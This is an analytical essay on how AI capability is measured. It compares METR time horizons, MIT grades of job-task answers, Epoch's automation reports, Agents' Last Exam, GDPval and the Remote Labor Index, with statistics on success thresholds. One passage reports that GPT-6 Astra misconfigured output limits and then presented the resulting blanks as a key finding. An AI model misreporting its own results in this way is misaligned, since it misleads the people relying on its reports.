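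The 50% horizon is also hard to estimate once a system gets close to the longest tasks in the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses.

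A few tasks can also shift the result. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR dropped the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing five machine-learning research tasks on which it had done well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop is noise from having a small suite.

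By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### What it would take to measure 99%

Suppose a tester wants to show that an AI system fails less than some fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, and it passes all $n$ trials. If the true failure rate were $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

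$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3 and $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is close to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. At 95% confidence, showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. If one trial fails, showing a rate below 1% takes about 470 trials.

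METR's note on limits also estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. METR has 228 tasks for the entire range from one second to 30 hours. If the longest tasks in each band were four times as long as the shortest, covering that range would take eight or nine bands, or at least 2,400 tasks.

Running each task more often wouldn't make up for having too few tasks. Fifty tasks with six attempts each give 300 results, but for most tasks the attempts either all succeed or all fail, so the results contain little more information than fifty separate trials. METR's suite has the same problem on a larger scale because its tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks. The note also stresses diversity because a narrow set of tasks might leave out the kind that the AI fails at in actual use.

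Measuring a 99% horizon would also require nearly flawless tasks. If a task has a faulty scoring program or unfair instructions, a correct answer counts as a failure. If 2% of tasks are broken like this, even a perfect system scores 98%, so no task length reaches a 99% success rate and every system's 99% horizon is zero. A 99% horizon is meaningful only if far fewer than 1% of pass/fail labels are wrong. METR says the tasks would also have to be very short at present, and reliable human times for such tasks are hard to get.

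METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so alike. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, since both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. METR acknowledges in its note on limits that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. Better performance on tasks a system passes only 20% of the time can even lower its 80% horizon, because the curve has too few parameters to fit both ends separately. If a system improved at long tasks but still made careless mistakes on short ones, the fit would partly hide this pattern.

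### Other curves and other clocks

In a March 2026 note, METR tried about ten alternative ways to relate task length to success. One capped the success rate at 99.5%, so that even the easiest task carries some chance of failure. Some used curves with thicker tails, and others replaced the fixed formula with local averages. For recent models, most of the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and they often raised the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. These changes were generally within METR's margins of error. Still, METR's standard curve probably overstates recent models' 50% horizons and understates their 80% horizons, so the true gap between the two may be smaller than the factor of ten that the curve gives for Opus 4.6.

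METR tested alternative curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. A logistic curve with one slope shared by every AI system predicted best. If the slope really is shared, every system's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so publishing the 80% figure as well adds no information. No system in the data would then be measurably more dependable than another with the same 50% horizon. The systems may really be alike in this way, or METR's task suite may be too small to detect a difference.

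Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption behind all the logistic versions, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as human time rises. Their fuller model also used item-response theory, the statistics of standardised exams, to estimate each task's difficulty for AI and each system's capability together. They tested the models on every task family, holding out a fifth of the families from the fitting at a time. Both models beat the shared-slope curve on all 12 accuracy measures, including those for horizons near 80% success.

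The spline is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range a longer task is hardly any harder for AI. Outside it, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that it is much easier for a system's horizon to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

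The flat stretch also makes horizons at high success rates imprecise. Where success barely changes with task length, a tiny change in the required rate moves the horizon a long way. Opus 4.6's implied horizons at 90% and 95%, 18 minutes and 5 minutes, both lie in this stretch. If a report states that "AI is 95% reliable on five-minute tasks", the true length could therefore be several times longer or shorter. Nguyen and Fithian saw the largest improvements for systems whose 50% horizons lie between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's confidence intervals. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

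The human times introduce further error. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times are the most likely to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data are often extreme by chance. By one uncertain calculation, correcting for the noise would lower the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%.

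METR also discards failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting these attempts raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people could not finish is probably longer than the successful times suggest. The doubling time of AI horizons changed by less than 10% under every treatment of the human data, so the speed of progress is a much firmer result than any one system's horizon, at least on tasks of this kind.

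Time horizons measured on software tasks do not carry over well to other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because the systems perceive screens poorly. For ordinary office tasks, Mertens and colleagues found that success rates fall much more gradually as tasks get longer.

### The objection that people fail too

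People also fail, and more often on long tasks, but a fixed success rate measures AI against perfection. If a professional completes a week-long task only half the time, it seems odd to call AI incapable for doing the same. An alternative measure compares AI with people instead. It fits one curve to the success rates of METR's human testers and another to those of an AI system, and defines the horizon as the task length at which the curves cross. The AI is more reliable than the people below that length and less reliable above it.

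Comparing a model's reliability with that of human testers can give quite different answers from METR's 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was a little over two hours, but the model was more reliable than the testers on tasks up to about 4.5 hours. The comparison also suggests faster progress. The task length up to which models are more reliable than the testers doubled every 1.9 months, over a period in which METR's 50% horizon doubled every seven months.

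Applied to Claude Opus 4.5, however, the measure gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The arithmetic explains why. On a chart of log-odds against the logarithm of task length, both curves are straight lines. If $a$ is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, the lines cross where

$$\ln t^* = \frac{a_{\text{AI}} - a_{\text{human}}}{\beta_{\text{AI}} - \beta_{\text{human}}}.$$

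When the two slopes are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero, so tiny changes in either slope move the crossing point towards infinity or back. The proposal warned against over-interpreting the figure, which shows only that the two lines were nearly parallel.

The crossing point also depends on how hard the human testers, a few dozen contractors, tried. Their fitted success rate on the hardest tasks was about 22%, and METR says that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If better-motivated people had succeeded about twice as often on the longest tasks, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would drop from 845,000 years to 35.9 minutes, well below the model's 50% horizon of almost five hours.

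The objection is sound, because an employer deciding whether to use AI wants to know whether it would do better than the person now doing the work, and METR's horizons don't measure that. But the comparison needs good data on how often capable, motivated people fail at each length of task, and METR collected its human data to measure how long tasks take. An employer can also use a fixed success rate to estimate how many failures to expect, and so how much checking to pay for. The task length at which AI and human success rates cross doesn't show this, because two systems could both match human reliability, one failing 5% of the time on one kind of task and the other failing 60% of the time on another.

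### The November 2026 update

By the autumn of 2026 the best systems had become too capable for the suite. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on skills that matter for AI research. The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

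On tasks with checkable answers, progress remains exponential. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025 was one doubling every six or seven months.

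A claim that a model "can finish" tasks of a given length is incomplete without a success rate. METR's headline horizons have used a 50% success rate. If GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon does too, the model fails about half its attempts at week-long tasks. Its 80% horizon would then be about four hours if its success curve is as shallow as the one METR fitted to Opus 4.6, or about eight hours if the alternative curves are more accurate.

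Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year. With a slope of 0.6, a system's 50% horizon is also ten times its 80% horizon. If slopes stay the same, the best systems will therefore succeed 80% of the time on week-long software tasks about a year after they first succeed half the time. The steeper alternative curves would shorten that wait to between eight and nine months.

AI systems did much worse on judgment tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

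A time horizon is difficult to define for work that is hard to verify, such as test design. To measure how often AI succeeds, evaluators must first decide what makes a test design useful, and experts may reasonably disagree about that. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

OpenAI has reported a similar gap, with its models doing less well on real tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify this gap. Naam extrapolated from Epoch AI's index of benchmark results and estimated that METR's 80% horizon for the best models in September 2026 would have been 26.7 hours. OpenAI's internal data implied a horizon of about 12 minutes at the same success rate, which is 133 times shorter. The figure for Google was about 9 minutes.

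These ratios compare an extrapolation with a measurement, and the 26.7 hours is Naam's reconstruction, not a figure METR published. Employees choose what to hand over, so their requests may include more vague or impossible tasks than a test suite does. Even if the reconstruction is too high by a factor of five, the gap is still more than twentyfold. Changing METR's curve moves its 80% horizons by a factor of two at most, so the choice of tasks and the standard for success probably matter more here than the statistics.

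## Workers' grades of AI answers to job tasks

METR's tasks are mostly software, and a program marks the answers. Much office work can't be marked this way, because only someone who knows the job can tell whether a staff rota or a training plan is good enough. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group, is a large test of AI on such work. Its July 2026 version has 60,845 grades of answers that 41 language models gave to scenarios based on 6,648 O\*NET tasks. A March draft had about 17,000 grades, and some of its results differ.

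### How the researchers collected the grades

The researchers first had GPT-4 pick out the O\*NET tasks on which a language model would cut a worker's time by at least 10%, which left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks (62.6%). GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of up to about 150 words for each of these tasks and checked that each scenario covered a meaningful part of the task, needed only a text answer and contained all the necessary information.

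Each model received the same prompt and answered in at most 700 words. The graders were US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. They first confirmed that a scenario was realistic and representative, then graded answers from five models without knowing that AI had written them. They also estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of problems such as failed attention checks, repetitive grades and implausible times.

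In one scenario, a restaurant's till has failed and a table of five needs three handwritten bills. Two of the bills share a $12 plate of calamari, which is half price during happy hour. One model put $6 on each bill, so the table would pay the full $12, and the grader marked it down for factual errors. A better answer put $3 on each. Another scenario asks for a hotel's weekend rota within a limit of 760 working hours. The weaker answer gave no total to support its assurance that the rota met the limit. The better one listed every shift, and the hours add up to the 514 it gave as the total.

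### What the quality bar changes

On the study's 1–9 scale, answers graded 4 to 6 need edits and those graded 1 to 3 need reworking. The median grade was 7, the lowest that needs no edits, so moving the passing grade by one point reclassifies many answers. Of all answers, 60% were at least minimally sufficient and 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's. Only about 10% were therefore acceptable but below average, and answers tended to be either good or in need of editing.

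The study's fitted curves of success against task length show how a time horizon depends on the success rate required. The figures below, for models released in 2025, follow from the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues report.

| Quality bar | All answers that meet it | 2025 models' success rate on one-hour tasks | Task length at which 2025 models succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7) | 60% | 66% | 333 hours |
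| Average worker (8) | 49.7% | 56% | 9 hours |
| Better than average (9) | 27% | 32% | 1 second |

Raising the bar from "minimally sufficient" to "average" lowers the success rate on a one-hour task by about ten percentage points, but it cuts the 50% horizon from 333 hours (two months of full-time work) to a little over a day. The curves imply both the 333-hour and the one-second figures, but neither should be taken literally, because 80% of the tasks in the sample take between half an hour and 25 hours. This is a reason to be cautious about quoting a horizon from this kind of data.

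### What the reliability threshold changes

For all 41 models together, at the lowest of the three quality bars, the fitted curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10} T,$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $T$ is the task's length in minutes. The unit is easy to confirm. The median task takes 2.75 hours, or 165 minutes, and putting 165 into the formula gives 60%, the same as the overall success rate. Putting in 2.75 would give 71%.

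Solving for $T$ gives the task length for any reliability threshold. The second column below lists these lengths for all the models. The third lists the lengths for August 2025 from a separate curve, which the researchers fitted to the best models of each quarter with a term for release date.

| Reliability threshold | All 41 models | Best models, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 hours | 1,300 hours |
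| 60% | 3 hours | 63 hours |
| 70% | 4 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| 80% | 3 seconds | 2.5 minutes |

These lengths come from rounded coefficients, and the top and bottom rows lie far outside the data. However, the bottom row agrees with the researchers' own calculation, in which the best models' horizon at an 80% success rate never exceeded about five minutes in the period they studied.

The table also gives a rough estimate of the share of tasks that meet a given success threshold, if every task is assumed to have the success rate its length predicts. For the 41 models together, more than nine-tenths of the tasks in the sample meet a threshold of 50%, about half meet 60%, and almost none meet 70%, because hardly any take under four minutes. For the best models of August 2025, the share falls similarly between thresholds of 60% and 80%. The same grades could therefore support an estimate of over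 90% or almost nothing, depending on the threshold.

Individual tasks vary around the curve, so some surely had success rates well above 80% and others well below 50%. One answer per model and scenario isn't enough to identify which. In *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, Thompson (2026), a co-author of the study, puts the best models' average success rate at about two-thirds and adds that getting from usually right to reliably right is often the most expensive step.

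Grading mistakes matter more as the threshold rises, for the same reason that faulty scoring programs do in METR's suite. One worker graded all five answers to a scenario, and no second grader checked the grades. Rejecting good answers and missing errors can both flatten the curve, because both make the grades of good and bad answers more alike.

### Why a flat curve makes the threshold decisive

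Write the curve as $\operatorname{logit} p = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} T$, where $\operatorname{logit} p$ is short for $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\beta$ is the slope, which is negative. Solving for task length at two thresholds, $p_1$ and a higher one $p_2$, and dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{T_{p_1}}{T_{p_2}} = 10^{(\operatorname{logit} p_2 - \operatorname{logit} p_1)/|\beta|}.$$

The intercept $\alpha$ has cancelled out. How much a stricter threshold shortens the horizon therefore depends only on the slope.

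Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% increases its logit by 1.39. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the curve from METR's data and got a slope of 1.08 (ignoring the sign), which makes the 80% horizon about 19 times shorter than the 50% horizon. With the slope of 0.27 from their own data, it is more than 100,000 times shorter. For the best models, the slope is 0.31 and the 80% horizon is about 30,000 times shorter.

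METR's published 50% and 80% horizons differ by less than a factor of 19. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gives that model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes, about 11 times shorter than its 50% horizon. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which compares the best AI models with weaker ones, uses a reported ratio of five. The slope of 0.6 quoted earlier for Opus 4.6 equals 1.4 on the scale used here, because METR measures task length in natural logarithms and the MIT curve uses powers of ten. The re-estimated slope of 1.08 may be low because it pools systems of different ability, which tends to flatten a curve. On all these METR estimates, changing the threshold changes the horizon by a factor of between 5 and 20 on software tasks, compared with many thousands on the MIT tasks.

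AI looks far better at office tasks than at software if it has to succeed half the time, but worse if it has to succeed 80% of the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's software tasks. The MIT curve for the best models of that month gives 1,300 hours on office tasks, almost 600 times longer. At 80%, METR's horizon for GPT-5 would be between 7 and 27 minutes, if it is 5 to 19 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The MIT figure at 80% is 2.5 minutes. The two studies define success differently, so the comparison is loose, but no single multiplier converts one set of horizons into the other.

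When success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the estimated rate moves the horizon a lot, even at a fixed threshold. In the March draft, the best models of mid-2024 succeeded half the time on tasks of three to four hours. In the July version, Mertens and colleagues report that models from the same quarter succeeded about 60% of the time on 1.5-hour tasks, and the July curve gives those models a 50% horizon of about 30 hours. The predicted success rate on a 3.5-hour task rose by only about seven percentage points between the two versions, but the horizon grew roughly eightfold.

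The estimated speed of progress is just as sensitive. On the July curve for the best models, the horizon doubles about every 2.7 months, much faster than the seven months METR first reported. Over a year, though, the success rate on a one-hour task rises only from 63% to 72%. Mertens and colleagues warn that a small upward shift in a nearly flat line produces a very short doubling time. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rate, which seems right for this data. Nguyen and Fithian cite the study as a case where the time a task takes a human predicts AI success poorly, as they found for METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

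The study's title refers to the same difference in slopes. If the curve is steep, a modest improvement takes AI from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at tasks near the tipping point, and the workers who do those tasks get little warning. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, the same improvement raises AI's success rate a little on tasks of every length, which they call a rising tide.

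### Why METR's curve is steeper

The researchers considered several possible reasons for the fourfold difference in slope. METR includes tasks that take people only seconds, on which AI almost never fails, but dropping the shortest tasks only lowered METR's slope from 1.08 to 0.99, so this explains very little of the difference. Pooling 41 models could also flatten the MIT curve, but the researchers did not find that curves for individual models were systematically steeper.

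They favour an explanation based on the kind of work. METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, such as finding a particular bug, while job tasks have many acceptable answers. In their simple model, a task is a chain of steps, each dependent on the one before, and AI fails the task at its first fatal mistake. The slope then reflects how quickly the number of dependent steps grows with the length of the task. A week of programming may contain a long chain, whereas a week spent on a training programme may consist largely of separate parts, any of which can be mediocre without ruining the rest. More random variation in outcomes also flattens the curve in this model, so differences of taste between graders could produce a flat curve even if AI were no better at long chains of steps.

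The difference can't come simply from software being unlike other subjects. In the March draft, computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of 0.25, slightly flatter than that draft's average of 0.31. Personal care and service had the steepest slope, at 0.93, and in most job families the slope could not be distinguished from zero.

The length of the answers is a more likely cause. The instructions to GPT-5 required scenarios that a person could answer well in three pages, and the models had 700 words for each answer. One scenario that a worker rated as a week's work asks for a nine-month leadership programme at a factory with 1,200 employees. The model has to describe the design and how the firm would evaluate it. The answer leaves out the week's meetings, union negotiation and revisions, and the remaining outline may be no harder for a model than an outline of something smaller. If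 the worker's time estimate covers the whole job and the grade covers only the outline, success will hardly fall as jobs get longer.

Errors in the time estimates could flatten the curve too, because random error in the variable on the horizontal axis pulls a slope towards zero. To test this, Mertens and colleagues ran a simulation in which they assumed the true slope was METR's 1.08, added random error to the task lengths workers had reported, and refitted the curve. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5, which they call implausibly large.

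That test overstates the error needed, because it treats the workers' reports as exact before adding the error. If the reports already contain errors, the true task lengths are closer together than the reported ones, and a smaller error is enough. The reported lengths vary 50-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the true lengths and the errors both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a median error of a factor of about 2.4 would reduce 1.08 to 0.27.

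Errors nearly that large are quite plausible. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports errors in expert estimates of task length that correspond to a median factor of about two. The MIT workers also estimated times without a stopwatch, nearly all of them after seeing the AI's answers. If their errors were as large as those of METR's experts, the true slope would be about 0.5. Noise could thus account for a substantial part of the gap, though probably not all of it. Even with a slope of 0.5, raising the success threshold from 50% to 80% would shorten the horizon several hundredfold.

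The slope also differs between parts of the data. It was 0.36 for the first 12,640 grades, when workers saw the models' answers in a fixed order, and 0.24 for the later ones, when the order was random. The 50% horizon is about 7,000 times as long as the 80% horizon with the first slope and about 500,000 times as long with the second. When the researchers compared tasks only within the same occupation, the slope fell to 0.17.

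### What the scenarios leave out

The 60% success rate covers only tasks that passed a screen for usefulness. If AI always failed the 37% of O\*NET tasks that GPT-4 screened out, the average over all O\*NET tasks would be about 38%. Mertens and colleagues also say that their sample probably favours occupations whose workers are easy to recruit, and that jobs that are hard to survey may also be harder to automate. In the March draft, success rates ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, but the 73% covers only the written part of those jobs.

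The scenarios supply information that AI would otherwise have to find, and in many of them the model describes how it would do a task instead of doing it. For the O\*NET task of helping students with coursework, the model has to outline how it would run a half-hour video call with a student who has dyslexia and an essay due the next day. A grade of 7 means that the plan is acceptable, but it doesn't show that AI could run the call.

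Some of the study's limitations make AI look worse than it is. All the models got one standard prompt with default settings, and a firm that tuned its prompts might get better answers. A 700-word cap must have hurt some answers to long tasks. But the limitations that make AI look better than it is seem more serious for anyone who reads the 60% as a share of work, which the researchers explicitly say not to do.

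The grades also leave out the cost of setting AI up. According to Thompson, the MIT group's earlier work on computer vision found that the tasks worth automating at the prices of the time accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for tasks AI could do. General-purpose language models are much cheaper to start using than custom vision systems, but firms still have to pay people to review the output and redo what fails.

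### Projections for 2030

Mertens and colleagues extend the best models' curve into the future by assuming that newer releases keep improving at the same rate. On that curve, the odds of success at any task length grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year. They project that by 2030 the best models will complete most text-based tasks at the following rates:

| Quality bar | Projected success rate by 2030 |
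|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 88–97% |
| Average worker | 85–96% |
| Better than average | 78–91% |

The success rate on a task of median length, 2.75 hours, would rise from about 70% in August 2025 to about 93% at the start of 2030. AI would still fail one attempt in 15 at the lowest quality bar, and would reach the rates that error-sensitive work needs later. The three ranges are much closer together than the three bars are in the current data, partly because the logistic curve narrows differences as rates approach 100%. The projection therefore relies heavily on the curve's shape in a region where the study has few observations. A different curve gave the researchers similar projections, but it also makes success rise smoothly towards 100%.

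The projected ranges are success rates, not shares of tasks. At the lowest quality bar, nearly every task in the sample would count as automatable with a threshold of 80%, but hardly any would with a threshold of 99%, since the highest projected rate is 97%.

Mertens and colleagues describe the projections as an upper bound, because the cost of ever-larger training runs and a possible slowdown in algorithmic progress could hold AI back. Later evidence makes it doubtful that they are an upper bound. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 time horizons on software tasks were doubling roughly twice as fast as before. Nobody has yet shown that progress on ordinary job tasks sped up in the same way. Thompson's two-thirds figure, published in November 2026, also describes models that were more than a year old by then.

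## Tests on whole projects against a professional standard

In the MIT study, workers graded written answers of at most 700 words, many of which only described how to do a job. Other researchers ask for the finished work, such as a spreadsheet, a floor plan, an edited video or a research report with charts. The AI gets a brief and a folder of files, works on a computer and hands in its own files. Someone who knows the work then compares these with what a professional produced, or with what an employer would accept from an employee. In one of the tests, a program does most of the comparing.

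These tests have explicit quality standards, unlike most ratings of task descriptions. Their best results still range from 2.5% to 65%, partly because some tests count finished jobs and others count the parts of a job that the AI got right.

### Two-thirds of the rubric, none of the tasks

Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do the work of Epoch's own staff. Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the first test, a February 2026 pilot in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his job to AI. The AI failed every task, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

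The larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports, came out in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model got about the same context as a new hire, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help.

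Epoch scored the outputs on a rubric that lists what it expects from an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still treat this score as a failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for revisions on every task if an employee had submitted it.

Both results can be true because a *rubric score* counts items and a pass requires all of them. For a task with $m$ items, let $x_k$ be 1 if the output meets item $k$ and 0 if it does not. Then

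$$\text{rubric score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} x_k, \qquad \text{pass} = \prod_{k=1}^{m} x_k .$$

An output is fully acceptable only if it meets every item on the rubric. Suppose a task has 20 items and the AI has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. Its expected rubric score is 65%, but it produces a fully acceptable output only about once in 5,500 attempts. To pass half the time, it would have to meet each item about 97% of the time.

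In practice, rubric items aren't independent, since a model that understands a task tends to meet many of them at once. In the extreme case, a model could meet every item on 65% of tasks and none on the others. An average rubric score of 65% can therefore go with any pass rate from zero to 65%, and Epoch's models were at the bottom of that range.

A report can earn marks for being clear, complete and well formatted even when a single mistake makes its main conclusion wrong. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, for example, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models.

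Hong and colleagues add that the AI may have met mostly the easier items. For instance, it could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. The 65% of items it met may therefore represent less than 65% of the effort. The score also leaves out the time a person needs to read the whole output and find which third is wrong.

A model that fails all 11 tasks could still have a true pass rate as high as 24% on similar work, at 95% confidence. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the set, because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. If that task had stayed in, the best model would probably have passed about one task in twelve. Fable 5.1's success rate was high enough for Epoch to partly automate chart-making, perhaps because a bad chart is quick to spot.

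Epoch tested six models on its own work again in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, although those two lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

### The same gap in the Berkeley benchmark

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, reports both kinds of number for the same outputs. The researchers collected its 1,490 tasks with the help of more than 250 professionals, who submitted projects they had already completed. The AI agent works on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use. A script then scores its files from 0 to 1 against a reference the agent never sees, and the agent passes only with a score of 1. For a machined part, the script might give a zero if the cutting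 tool would collide with anything, and otherwise base the score on how closely the surface matches the design.

The researchers tested agents on tasks from the roughly 150 they have made public. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the tasks they ran. The tasks fall into three tiers of difficulty.

| Tier | Average score | Full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (easiest) | 64.7% | 38.1% |
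| Full-Spectrum | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 11.2% | 0% |

On the easiest tier, Codex's average score was almost the same as the best models' score at Epoch, but Codex got full marks on more than a third of the tasks. Its other outputs averaged about 43%. The two measures can also rank agents differently. A simplified agent that the researchers built around the same model had a higher average than Codex on this tier, 67.4%, but got full marks on fewer tasks, 32.8%.

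Reporters have tended to quote the pass rate. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) took its headline from an earlier set of the Berkeley results, in which Codex passed 26.2% of all tasks and 8.6% of the hardest. The easiest tier could also have supported a headline that agents score 65% on professional work. Epoch put the two-thirds figure in the subheading of its October article, and "None met our employee standard" in the summary of its November report. The rubric score is easier to misread, because "65% on real work tasks" sounds like 65% of the work, but in Epoch's test the AI did none of the tasks to standard.

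### Preferred to an expert's work, or accepted by a client

In two tests from October 2025, people compare the AI's work with a professional's instead of grading it against a rubric. GPT-5 scored 39% on one and 1.7% on the other.

The 39% comes from GDPval, a test by OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built its 1,320 tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from a person and from AI models, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the AI's work to the person's or called it a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, at 47.6%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for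 GPT-5. All of these models are more than a year older than the ones in Epoch's tests, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models would score.

GDPval compares AI's work with a professional's, so its results are not success rates in the usual sense. A second, equally good professional would win half the comparisons that were not ties. A score of 50% therefore indicates rough parity with an expert, and the 47.6% does not mean that AI fails at 52.4% of tasks.

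To test a lower quality bar, the researchers also asked more experts to rate a sample of the outputs that had lost to a human's. The experts rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, with about 3% catastrophic, and preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of cases. The rest, nearly half, were usable but weaker than the human's. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 18% of all its outputs were unfit for use, including nearly 2% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Lowering the bar from "at least as good as an expert" to "usable" therefore roughly doubles the success rate, from 39% to about 82%.

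GPT-5's 1.7% comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI, a data company, built with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought past projects from freelancers, along with the original briefs and files, and kept 240, including work in architecture, game development, product design and video. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. An AI's deliverable passes if two of three graders judge that it is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

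The researchers first tried a rubric for each project, but gave it up because a deliverable in work such as design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. The rubrics for the index left out things that a client cares about, which is a different problem from Epoch's, where the models missed items that were in the rubric.

The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. Those six were cheaper than average, so they accounted for only 1.2% of the total price of all the projects. Many of the failures were easy to see, such as an empty file or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualisations.

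In June 2026 the trade magazine *Human Resources Director* described the same index, with updated results, as a new Scale AI benchmark. *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the best agent by then was Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded on ten projects (4.17%), four more than Manus. That result predates the models that lead Epoch's tests.

GPT-5's results on the two tests differ mainly because the tasks differ. GDPval's tasks are shorter, and their prompts set out everything the model needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, so that the model had to work out where to find data and how to present it, GPT-5 did worse. The index has far more visual and interactive work, such as building designs and games, which an agent has to look at or play to check. The pass rules also differ, but both compare the AI's output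 with a professional's, so they probably explain less of the gap.

### One attempt or many

| Test | What counts as success | Partial credit | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | No | Three per task, averaged |
| Remote Labor Index | Two of three graders say a client would accept it and it matches the freelancer's | No | No |
| Agents' Last Exam | Full marks from a script | Yes, in a separate average score | Three, for some agents |
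| Epoch Automation Reports | The output meets every rubric item | Yes, in the rubric score | No |

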